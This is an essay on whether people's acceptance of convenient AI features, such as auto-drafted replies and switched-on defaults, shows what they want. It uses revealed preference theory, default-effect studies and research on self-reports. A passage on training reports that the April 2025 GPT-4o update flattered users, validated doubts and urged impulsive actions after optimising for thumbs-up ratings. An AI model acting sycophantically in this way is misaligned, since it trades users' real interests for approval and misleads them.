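# Does accepting convenient AI show what people really want?

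## The question and the argument behind it

People accept much of what AI systems offer because accepting is easy. They send the reply an email program drafted, leave AI summaries on above their search results, or let an assistant pick the restaurant. Some of them say they dislike these habits, and some come to regret them. One interpretation is that what people do with a product is the best evidence of what they want from it, so a company that builds more of the same is serving them. Another is that easy acceptance shows little except that accepting was easy. The disagreement matters in practice because companies train AI systems partly on records of how people respond to them.

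Ruth is an imaginary user. An update to her phone's messaging app added an assistant that reads each incoming message and offers a reply. When a friend writes that her father is in hospital, the assistant drafts a warm and competent answer, and Ruth presses send. She sends its drafts unchanged most days, to most of her friends, which saves her a few minutes and the effort of finding something to say. She has not turned the assistant off, but when her sister asks about it, Ruth says she would rather write her own messages.

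Some real people are in Ruth's position, and others are in much more extreme versions of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, using a tool that summarises chats without exposing the raw text. In one cluster, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They received scripts with emojis and sending times, and appeared to use them word for word. Elsewhere in the data, people who had sent AI-drafted messages later told Claude they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Cases this extreme are rare. The researchers assessed each conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found even the most common severe form in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That figure doesn't show how many people are in Ruth's milder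 position.

Not everyone shares her complaint. All the interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) had used AI for suggestions on personal communication. A few still thought it insincere when others did so, and one hoped that people would get to know her "through my own expressions". But most saw a friend's or partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. One woman nearly cried with gratitude when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her.

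### Acquiescence and its near relations

Ruth is acquiescing, which means going along with an AI system or feature without having actively chosen it over a real alternative. The assistant came with an update, and its drafts appear by default.

Ruth chooses in a thin sense every time she presses send, since she could write the message herself. But an active choice involves comparing the options and picking one, and Ruth has never done that with the assistant. If she had tried a month with the drafts and a month without, and then kept them, she would have actively chosen them. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of choice, and design can move a person from one to the other. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with writing letters and reflections of gratitude, reports that 7% of participants asked for control over when the AI appeared. One of them wrote, "I wish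 I could not see it until I knew I needed it", and proposed a button to open it. With such a button, a person who got a draft would at least have asked for one.

People can actively choose something without endorsing it. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of their own choice, habit or desire. The users who typed "give me the script" to Claude made an active choice, but that alone does not show whether they would endorse the habit. Other people do endorse it. According to *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), which examines online discussions of AI in romantic communication, many users separate authenticity of feeling from authenticity of phrasing and think sincerity depends on the feeling. If Ruth reasoned that way, her drafts would be hers in the respect she cared about. But another user in the same material said that an apology written by AI "isn't really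 coming from you". People can also endorse things they never chose. Ruth didn't pick her phone's spellchecker, but she would probably approve of it if asked.

Resignation looks like acquiescence from the outside, but a resigned person wants something else and goes along because resisting seems futile or too hard. Ruth would be resigned if she had switched the assistant off twice and an update had turned it back on each time, or if her friends had come to expect replies within a minute and she couldn't keep up by hand. If she were acquiescent instead, she might not have formed a view until her sister asked.

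Dependence concerns what a person could still do without the system. One participant in the gratitude study reported getting less involved as the writing went on, until it felt like "completely relying on the ai". *PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire for people who want to examine how much mental work they hand to AI, asks whether they get an AI to write personal or sensitive messages first, and whether they find it easier to work through something difficult with an AI than to talk to someone. Ruth would say yes to the first question, but that would show only a habit. A yes to the second would be more worrying, though it would not prove that she could not manage alone.

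Dependence need not be bad either. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation. In their account, a lost skill matters when someone needs it to perceive the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. They also think that whether handing a decision to someone else is good or bad depends on how it affects the person's beliefs, judgements and actions. Finding words for a frightened friend may well be a skill that matters in this way, at least for someone who values writing her own messages.

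The log on Ruth's phone would read "draft offered, draft sent" whether she was acquiescing, choosing, endorsing, resigned or dependent. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a small writing experiment, provides some evidence that records of use can miss how people experience the help. People whose AI help drew on their own reading highlights relied on it more and accepted more of its output than a comparison group, but reported less autonomy and less ownership of the text. The experiment detected no difference in satisfaction, so a company that asked only whether users were satisfied might not have noticed the lower autonomy and ownership.

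### The argument in four premises

Someone who thinks that Ruth's behaviour settles what she wants, and what the assistant should do, can argue like this:

1. People accept convenient AI and keep using it.
2. What people choose shows what they prefer.
3. The preference so shown is the one that counts as theirs.
4. Aligned AI, meaning AI that acts in accordance with people's values, should serve that preference, and its makers may treat the choice as permission.

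Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came close to stating the argument's second and third premises in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When asked how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy, he replied, "People use stuff that's valuable for them." He added that when someone finds a habit really valuable and an observer thinks it is bad, the person with the habit is usually right. He also said that one of the main uses of Meta's assistant was already talking through difficult conversations, such as those with a girlfriend or a boss.

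This is a strong warning against paternalism, because designers are often wrong about other people's lives. But Zuckerberg is describing someone who both uses a product and judges it valuable, whereas Ruth's use conflicts with her judgement. Patel, who described himself as fairly libertarian on such matters, raised the same doubt about TikTok when he said he was not sure its users would say they were happy with the time they spend on it. Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth's use or what she told her sister better shows what she wants.

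The first premise is the safest of the four. It concerns only what people do, so surveys in which users also voice disapproval do not contradict it. Its main weakness is the word "accept", which covers everything from enthusiastic choice to resignation.

The second premise infers what people want from what they do. Economists distinguish a revealed preference, which is a ranking of options inferred from a person's choices, from a stated preference, which the person reports in words or in a survey. Ruth's revealed preference seems to be for sending the draft over typing, but she says she prefers typing. Even her revealed preference is unclear, because she may like the assistant's prose or may just like having answered by nine o'clock, and her taps are consistent with both.

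Suppose, though, that Ruth does prefer the draft when she sends it. The third premise then implies that this preference outranks any other she has, including her considered preference, the one she would hold if she were informed and had time to think. No amount of usage data could establish, without further argument, that what she prefers when tired at breakfast should count for more than what she would prefer on reflection.

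In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a related cluster of views "preferentist". It includes the ideas that human behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy preferences, and that an AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can. They reject this cluster and argue that most technical approaches to alignment assume some of it. In their view, an assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on those standards. If they are right, the fourth premise would be doubtful even if the first three were true, because a good assistant might sometimes have reason not to serve the preference a person's behaviour reveals.

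The fourth premise also joins two claims that need separate defences, because either could be true without the other. The first is that Ruth's choice is evidence of her values, which an assistant should then serve. The second is that her choice gives permission, so she has no grounds for complaint when the company carries on.

Giving permission is different from providing evidence of a preference. Suppose Ruth breaks her wrist, reads an AI assistant's terms, and turns it on for six weeks to write everything for her. She has clearly given permission, but her use of the assistant reveals almost nothing about how she likes to talk to her friends. Now suppose a company correctly predicts that Ruth would enjoy having drafts, and so sets its assistant to read her private messages without asking. The company is right about her preference but doesn't have her permission. A surgeon who knows that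 a patient would want an operation still has to ask. Anyone can gather evidence about what Ruth prefers, and that evidence can be stronger or weaker. Only Ruth can give permission, which covers particular things done by particular people. The preferentist theses that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe are about what people prefer and what AI should do about it, which is a separate question from permission.

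### How behaviour gets into an AI system

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems reliably act according to human values. Nobody can write those values down as a formula, so developers rely heavily on people's reactions to learn what they are.

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using an enormous amount of it. They then train it to imitate good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to score AI outputs. These judgements are typically pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two possible replies to the message about the father in hospital, for example, and marks the better one. From many such comparisons, the reward model learns to predict which reply a rater would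 pick, so it can score replies no rater has seen. The assistant learns to write whatever scores well, so if flattery swayed the raters, it learns to flatter, a failing researchers call sycophancy.

Ordinary users supply signals too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this worked for ChatGPT. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can serve as a reward signal during training. Before a release, the company also runs A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version, and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Retention, the share of people still using a product some weeks later, is a usage measure of this general kind. Ruth never rates anything, so if she appears in data like these, it is only through her usage.

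In April 2025 these signals misled OpenAI. An update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings, among other changes. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI followed their response and launched it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote of user feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The people who pressed thumbs-up were acting more deliberately than Ruth does, and even their approval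 was a poor guide.

Developers now train models towards written specifications of how a model should behave, as well as on human reactions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target for training and evaluation, and mentions a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The October 2026 version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent among its five core values. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), applies almost directly to Ruth's case. It describes acceptable forms of reliance as those that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be content never to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if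 they have said they want to improve their own abilities.

Developers train AI systems on preferences generated by language models as well as human ones, as Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Sharma and colleagues add that training often includes synthetic data produced from written specifications. They say human feedback is still central, and that most datasets of it capture short-term preferences.

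In writing, Anthropic has already rejected the third premise, at least for reliance, because it gives more weight to what Ruth would endorse on reflection than to what she does at breakfast. Applying that standard is harder, since an AI judge that scores an assistant's conduct against the sentence about reliance needs some idea of what Ruth would endorse, and the sentence doesn't supply one. Her taps are plentiful and free to collect, but no dataset includes her remark to her sister.

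## What accepting a convenient option reveals

Ruth's taps count as evidence of what she wants only under a theory that links choices to wants. The usual one is revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Economists then explained purchases by assuming that buyers maximise utility, roughly their satisfaction, which nobody could measure with much certainty. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she has revealed a preference for A over B.

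A single choice can't conflict with anything, so the theory needs a condition that a series of choices could fail. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks x when y is available must never pick y when x is available. Suppose Ruth's app offers a draft or a blank box, and she sends the draft. The next week the app adds a voice message as a third option, and she types in the blank box. The draft and the blank box were available both times, so no fixed ranking of the options explains both choices. If her choices satisfy the axiom and also contain no loops (draft over typing, typing over voice, voice over draft), an economist can describe her as if she were following a ranking.

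In practice, Ruth sends the draft most days and types her own message on others, though she has the same two options each time. Taken literally, that violates the axiom unless she is indifferent between them. A good reply is that confirming a dentist's appointment and consoling a friend are different choices, and that she is consistent about each. But this reply depends on knowing something about Ruth that her taps don't show.

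The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen turned this kind of difficulty into a general objection. In an example from a 1993 article, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which the weak axiom forbids, yet her behaviour is sensible. An economist can save the axiom by treating "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options. But to know that being last matters, the economist must already know why she chose as she did. And if any difference between two occasions can make the options different, no behaviour could violate the axiom.

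Sen also stressed that people choose for reasons other than their own advantage. *Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives* (Silva-Leander and Seth, 2017) extends Samuelson's model to choices made from moral as well as self-interested motives. Ruth may send the draft because her friend is frightened and shouldn't have to wait for an answer. If so, a company would be mistaken to conclude from her tap that she likes drafts.

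The word "preference" is also ambiguous. In older models, people have preferences with some content, such as a liking for whatever gives more pleasure, and their choices follow from these. Revealed preference theory instead starts from choice. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, it takes choice as basic and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of choice behaviour. In that sense, "Ruth prefers the draft" means little more than "Ruth regularly picks the draft". That claim is hard to dispute, but it gives an AI company no reason to serve the preference. The argument for convenient AI needs a preference in the fuller sense, something that matters to Ruth. Her choices are evidence of such a preference, but they can mislead.

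### What effort does to the choice

With convenient AI, the most obvious way for the evidence to mislead is through effort. Suppose Ruth owes her aunt a thank-you letter and her assistant has drafted one. If she is weighing the letters against the work, she accepts the draft when

value of the AI's letter ≥ value of her own letter − effort of writing it.

Suppose her own letter would be worth 10 to her, the AI's letter is worth 7, and the effort of writing takes away 4. Writing her own would leave her with 6, which is less than 7, so she accepts the AI's. If the effort takes away only 2, perhaps because it is Saturday and she has slept, writing leaves her with 8, so she writes her own, even though she values the two letters the same as before.

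Her acceptance therefore shows only that her own letter isn't better by more than 4. She might think it slightly better, much worse or exactly as good. She has ranked the AI's letter with no work against her own letter with four units of work, under one particular interface, rather than ranking the letters themselves. Refusal is more informative, because when she writes despite an effort of 2, she shows that she values her own letter by more than 2 above the AI's. Someone who saw her choice on both days could place the gap between 2 and 4, but a company that sees only the tired evenings can't.

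The interface affects how much effort writing takes. Suppose that in the Saturday case, before she can write, Ruth has to dismiss the draft and then decline an offer to improve her text, which together adds 1 to the effort. Writing now nets her 7, the same as accepting, and by the rule above she accepts. The company has gained an acceptance without improving its letter. A tool that instead reminded her what her aunt sent and left the writing to her could lower the effort from 4 to 2, and the number of accepted drafts would fall.

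### Real costs and passing reluctance

Still, saving effort is often a good reason to accept a convenient option. If Ruth had forty thank-you letters to write, or if writing hurt her wrist, she could accept the drafts and always stand by that decision. Time spent on the letter is also time away from sleep or her children, and an account of what she wants would be wrong if it left this out.

But some reluctance soon passes. The blank page looks awful for half a minute, and the feeling is gone once she has written a sentence. If she gives in to it, she may later say it was a silly reason. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) uses the economist David Laibson's model of one version of this. In the model, a person with present bias counts whatever happens now in full but multiplies everything in the future by a fraction, β.

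Suppose that the true effort of writing the letter is 2, that Ruth's β is one half, and that the value of either letter comes later, when her aunt reads it. On Sunday, when she plans for Tuesday, both the effort and the value are in the future. β reduces them equally, so it doesn't affect her choice, and she intends to write her own letter, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 7 for the draft. On Tuesday evening the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the value of either letter still counts for half. Writing is now worth 5 − 2 = 3 and the draft is worth 3.5, so she sends the draft.

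A Ruth with no present bias and a true effort of 4 would make the same tap. Her choice on Sunday would distinguish the two cases, because the unbiased Ruth would already have planned to use the draft. An app could collect this evidence by asking people in advance which messages they want help with, then comparing their answers with what they do on the day.

Such a comparison would reveal a conflict but not settle it. Goldin and Reck note that an economist can evaluate welfare by either the short-term or the long-term view, and their model doesn't determine which to use. People usually favor the plan made on Sunday, which seems right when the reluctance passes and nothing is lost. But people who make plans on Sunday also forget how tired they will be on Tuesday. If Ruth, looking back, says she really was exhausted and the letter could not have been worth the effort, then the effort was a real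 burden and her plan was the mistake.

Design can affect either kind of effort. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024), a review of earlier studies, lists a lack of friction as a potentially harmful pattern because it can make use effortless but impulsive. The review also notes that some of these patterns are useful, which is surely true of low friction. Removing a pointless form saves everyone time, but it is less clear that Ruth benefits from losing the pause in which she would have remembered that she wanted to write this one herself.

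In other cases, people use AI to avoid real effort that someone else has imposed. For *Not everyone wants to use AI*, Bekele (2025) interviewed Noella Williams, a social media coordinator whose job required about 15 posts a day. Williams opposes AI on environmental grounds, but she used ChatGPT to write the posts because, she said, "you could only keep up" that way. She would have appeared as an adopter in her employer's usage figures, but her use shows only that she preferred ChatGPT to falling behind at that workload. With a quota of five posts, she might well have written them all herself.

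### Defaults and the people who ignore them

A default is what happens if a person does nothing, and it can have a much larger effect than the effort of changing it would suggest. Goldin and Reck use records from a large American health care and insurance firm, which in April 1998 changed how new staff joined its pension plan. Before then, employees had to sign up, and 49.1% did. Afterwards the firm enrolled them unless they objected, and 85.9% stayed in. The new procedure is unlikely to have changed how much people wanted a pension. So at least a third of the staff would have been in or out of the plan depending on the default, and if we simply inferred their preferences from their choices, we would reach opposite conclusions about the same people.

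Behavioural welfare economists try to judge what is good for people when their choices shift in this way. They call the default a frame, a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but not which option they prefer. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious criterion, which Goldin and Reck describe as inferring a preference only from choices that a person makes consistently. If Ruth sends drafts when they appear automatically but types when she has to press a button to get one, the criterion does not establish whether she prefers sending drafts or typing.

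Goldin and Reck raise two problems with this criterion. Most data show each person's choice under only one frame, so nobody can tell who is consistent. The criterion also gives no information about the inconsistent people, whom the default affects. Their method addresses the first problem by comparing groups. Suppose a company turns an AI feature on by default for a randomly chosen half of its users, and 80% keep it on. For the other half, the feature is off by default, and 30% turn it on. The users then divide as follows.

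| Group | If the feature starts on | If the feature starts off | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want it | keep it | switch it on | 30% |
| Do not want it | switch it off | leave it off | 20% |
| Follow the default | keep it | leave it off | 50% |

The 30% who switched the feature on and the 20% who switched it off all acted against the default, so presumably the first group wants it and the second doesn't. These two groups are the consistent choosers, and 60% of them (30 out of 50) want the feature. The other half of the users would keep whatever setting the company chose, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they want it. In general, if a share p switches the feature on when it is off by default, and a share q keeps it when it is on by default, the proportion of consistent choosers who want it is p ÷ (p + 1 − q).

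Getting from two percentages to three groups requires the assumption that a default only ever moves people towards itself, which Goldin and Reck call frame monotonicity. This assumption may well fail for AI features. Some people are annoyed when a company switches a feature on for them and turn it off, though they would have turned it on themselves if they had found it in a menu. Suppose that 10% of users are like this. The same 80% and 30% would then come from 20% who want the feature, 10% who don't, 60% who follow the default and 10% who defy it. The share of consistent choosers who want the feature would be two-thirds, not 60%. Ignoring defiers always moves the estimate towards one half, because it adds equal numbers of them to the apparent supporters and the apparent opponents.

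The method has three other requirements:

- The default must not change what people want. It would if they took it as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened at the pension firm, because employees whom it had not enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions to the new default rate.
- The two groups must be alike. A company that shipped the feature on in one country and off in another couldn't use the comparison without further work.
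- People who would choose the same thing under either default must really prefer it. This fails if some other bias affects them both times. If present bias leads people to switch on a drafting tool, they will count among the 30% who want it even if they would rather write.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet for convenient AI, because the method removes the influence of the default but not of momentary temptation. "Wants it" in the table means only that the person's choice stays the same when the default changes, which is a much weaker claim than that they would want it on reflection.

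Under the four assumptions, between 30% and 80% of all users want the feature, depending on what the half who follow the default want. At the pension firm, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of these wanted to enrol. Goldin and Reck estimated what the rest wanted in two ways. Assuming that followers wanted the same as consistent choosers of similar age, pay, sex and race, they estimated that about 71% of followers preferred enrolment. The estimate was 56% under a model in which people act against a default only when the gain outweighs the mental effort of deciding. Both estimates used the same data on choices, and they differed because they assumed different reasons for following defaults.

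In the model that includes mental effort, following a default shows that the person has little at stake, just as accepting the letter showed that the gap was no bigger than the effort. But this inference assumes that she knows what is at stake, and someone who has never noticed the setting hasn't weighed the stakes against the effort.

A company could find out more by making the switch easier to use. Goldin and Reck illustrate the idea with an invented internet firm that wants to use customers' data. When it asks first, 40% agree, and when it makes agreement the default, 65% leave it in place. A slight majority (53%) of the customers who choose the same option under both defaults are happy to share. If simpler privacy controls brought the two figures to 45% and 50%, an extra 20% of customers would choose consistently, and only a quarter of these would want to share. The firm would have been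 badly wrong to assume that they had the same preferences as the customers who were already choosing consistently. Companies that already run A/B tests could do this for an AI feature quite cheaply, by varying the default and the number of steps it takes to change it.

### AI features that arrive switched on

Many AI features reach people inside software they already had. Bekele gives the example of Microsoft adding its Copilot assistant to Word and Excel. Bekele also quotes the technology reporter Brian Merchant, who disputes the industry's story that consumer demand drove the spread of generative AI. Merchant argues that the details of how companies deployed these features "paint a starkly different picture".

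For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI-related changes in 53 pieces of software over four months from September 2024. The examples came from their own use and from friends, colleagues and followers on social media. The researchers then compared the designs with an existing catalogue of deceptive patterns, which are interface designs that steer people against their own interests.

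Several of their examples would distort a usage count in ways that the effort rule predicts. The search engine Qwant put a large box of AI-generated text above its web results, so people had to scroll further to reach them. In the note-taking program Notion, pressing the space bar could open the AI assistant, whereas other commands needed a slash. Some people who open the assistant that way do so by mistake, so their "use" isn't a choice at all. Other products let people refuse only temporarily, with buttons such as "maybe later". The exercise app Strava introduced AI comments on people's activities without a way to turn them off, so 100% of users would keep the feature even if they all hated it.

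As Beignon and colleagues acknowledge, their sample is not representative, and it leans towards software they use themselves. Their main concern is AI's environmental impact, and they didn't measure what users wanted. They also don't claim that the designers meant harm, or that people were fooled about using AI. So the study can't show that people dislike these features, but it does show how widely AI usage figures depend on design decisions, at companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe.

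A sharper case is Muse Image, an image generator that Meta launched on Tuesday 7 July 2026. Users could name a public Instagram account and have the model use that account's pictures. The setting that allowed this was on by default, according to MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026). Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that account holders who objected had to opt out, and that they were not notified when somebody made an image with their likeness. The talent agency CAA called on Meta to ask people first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and everyone else on Instagram to switch the setting off. By Friday Meta had withdrawn the feature. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company wrote that it had wanted "to give people control over whether their public content could be referenced",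 and that the feature had "missed the mark".

People had control because they could opt out, but they would also have had control if the setting had started off. As Goldin and Reck point out about their invented firm, the two policies can support different conclusions about what customers prefer. Meta's announcement gave no figures for opt-outs. Even if 99% of public accounts had still had the setting on by Friday, this would show only that 1% had heard about it, minded and acted within three days. Whether the silence of the other 99% could count as permission is a separate question. The number of images people made would be no better as evidence, because the people making the images were often not the people in them.

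Meta's withdrawal of the feature doesn't show that most Instagram users opposed it, either. The loudest objections came from actors, whose living depends on their likeness, and from their representatives. The actor Hannah Einbinder, for example, urged her followers to turn the setting off (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, Reuters). Users with few followers and no public career may have been indifferent or even amused. The protest showed that some people objected strongly, and Meta decided that was enough reason to withdraw the feature. With an opt-in version, which CAA and SAG-AFTRA were both asking for, Meta could have counted the people willing to let strangers make pictures from their photographs.

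## Reasons to trust behaviour over words

Doubts about what Ruth's taps show don't make her words more reliable. She risked nothing by telling her sister that she would rather write her own messages, and her sister may have hoped to hear it. Sending a draft has consequences, because a friend reads it and Ruth has to stand by it. A good deal of recent evidence also suggests that people misreport their use of AI, misjudge why they want it, and struggle to put their preferences into words.

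### Respectable answers

Surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points, according to *Underreporting of AI use* by Ling, Kale and Imas. The researchers suspected social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers', because students who hide their own use have less reason to hide other people's. The students reported about 30 points more use among their peers than for themselves. The public broadcaster KQED pointed out that the students may have under-reported their own use, overestimated their peers', or both.

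A list experiment doesn't rely on students' guesses about their peers. Each student sees several statements and reports only how many are true of them. Some students get an extra statement about cheating with AI, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who cheat, without anyone having to admit to it. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much AI cheating as they did by asking directly.

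So people do distort their answers about AI. But these students were hiding what they did, while Ruth admits that she sends the drafts. Kale thinks students hide their use because they are ashamed and don't want their peers to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work. Some may only fear that judgment, but others may agree with it, in which case their secret use is a poor guide to what they endorse.

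What people say about AI can also be biased in its favour. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed with his interviewer that the setting matters, and that workers might exaggerate their AI use if their employers want them to use it. Ruth might have praised the assistant if her boss, rather than her sister, had asked about it.

### Knowing one's own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their choices and mostly make up plausible explanations afterwards. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 50 people who handle email at work. Each participant saw 15 pairs of imaginary email requests and picked the one in each pair they would rather have AI help with. The pairs were drawn from 16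 requests that differed in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine.

The researchers used these 750 choices to estimate how strongly the group wanted help with each email. Their Bradley-Terry model gives each email a strength, and the chance that email A is chosen over email B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Effort correlated with these strengths at 0.597, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency as the most important of the four factors.

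The researchers call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort had 2.18, so participants ranked them almost equally. Relying on the stated rankings also lost little accuracy. A rule weighted by those rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule weighted by the choices themselves. The first rule exaggerated the near tie by giving urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, and the second had the advantage of weights drawn from the participants' own choices. Still, it is striking that participants ranked urgency first when it did not predict their choices. They mentioned it in 20% of the explanations they gave right after choosing and in 66% of their reflections at the end.

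But the behaviour in this study was itself an answer to a hypothetical question, because nobody received or sent a draft. The participants were also wrong about why they wanted help, but that doesn't show they were wrong about whether they wanted it. Ruth could misunderstand her reasons for preferring her own messages and still prefer them. Since effort makes people more willing to accept a draft whatever they think of it, the correlation doesn't show that they liked the AI's writing.

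People can also know their reasons quite well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each with nine listed attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations without these participants were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people who saw all of someone's choices were less accurate about that person's weights, so the choosers probably relied partly on introspection.

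The two studies may have found different results because they presented the options differently. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes, whereas people in the email study had to infer urgency and effort from the emails. Ruth's phone doesn't list any attributes when it offers her a draft, so her situation may be closer to that of the people in the email study.

People can also mispredict what they will do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would prefer to do various small tasks alone or with an AI model. A second group did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, but the second used it for 47%. On the easier versions of the tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. A company that relied on the first group's answers would have underestimated how much people would use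 its chatbot.

People who use AI to save time might do better without it. In one experiment, people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it. If someone uses a chatbot for a sum because she thinks it will be quicker, her choice shows that she wants to finish sooner, which she could have done by working out the sum in her head.

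### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether AI predicts people's choices better from their earlier choices or from their written instructions. Each of the 267 American subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could consult their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs. For each subject, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude the first 13 choices and another copy the prompt, and had both predict the new choices. The subjects could win real money from their own decisions or from the agents', so they had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

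The copy that had the choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and the copy that had the prompt predicted 71%, a difference of less than half a question per person over 13 lotteries. With no information about the subject, Claude predicted 65%, so the prompts gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the choices did. But two choices were enough to match the prompt, as long as they weren't from the easy pairs.

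The weakness seems to be in people's writing rather than in language itself. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write prompts based on subjects' first 13 choices. Claude's prompts averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with 240 for the human ones. An agent that followed Claude's prompts predicted 73% of the new choices.

Choices had the biggest advantage over prompts for people who don't follow the standard theory of risk. Suppose someone takes a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but then takes a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so under expected utility theory, in which people maximise their average utility, she would choose the same way both times. Many people don't, and it is hard to write a short prompt that makes an agent choose as they do. Among subjects who showed no patterns of this sort, choices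 had no significant advantage. Each additional pattern lowered the prompt's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and the choices' accuracy by 2.6.

Subjects weren't good at telling which method suited them, either. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, leaving aside ties, which is too close to half to rule out guessing.

All this is good evidence that choices can help an AI system predict further choices. It is much weaker evidence about what people endorse, because the agents were scored on how well they matched the subjects' later choices. If a subject wrote that she wanted to stop betting on long shots but kept betting on them, an agent that copied her habit would score higher than one that followed her prompt. Similarly, a person who saw the $30 and $40 lotteries side by side might decide that one of her choices had been a mistake,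 but an agent trained to match her would repeat it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias or a wish for approval makes their words differ from their choices.

The subjects were also very unlikely to be merely acquiescing. They had passed a comprehension quiz. The screen showed both options with their odds and average payments, and neither was a default, whereas Ruth's app has never presented her options that way.

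### The price of a month without AI

People can say they value something without giving anything up for it, so another approach is to ask how much money they would accept to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the answers to estimate what share of users would refuse each amount. On average, users required $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026.

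Multiplying these averages by the number of adult users and by twelve months gives a total benefit of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, but the number of users had grown.

The median is far lower than the mean. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. In 2025, a typical user would have given up every chatbot for a month for roughly the price of a coffee, though the paper puts the median at about $3.40 in the abstract and the table but $2.27 in the text. A minority pulls the mean up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% refused even $500. If 12% of all users would hold out for at least that much, they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean, even though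 the researchers capped valuations at $500.

The results give some support to those who trust behaviour over words. Regular users put a higher price on AI than occasional users did, as we would expect if people use most what they value most. But using AI for writing, as Ruth does, was not significantly linked to the price once the researchers controlled for how often people used AI and for other differences.

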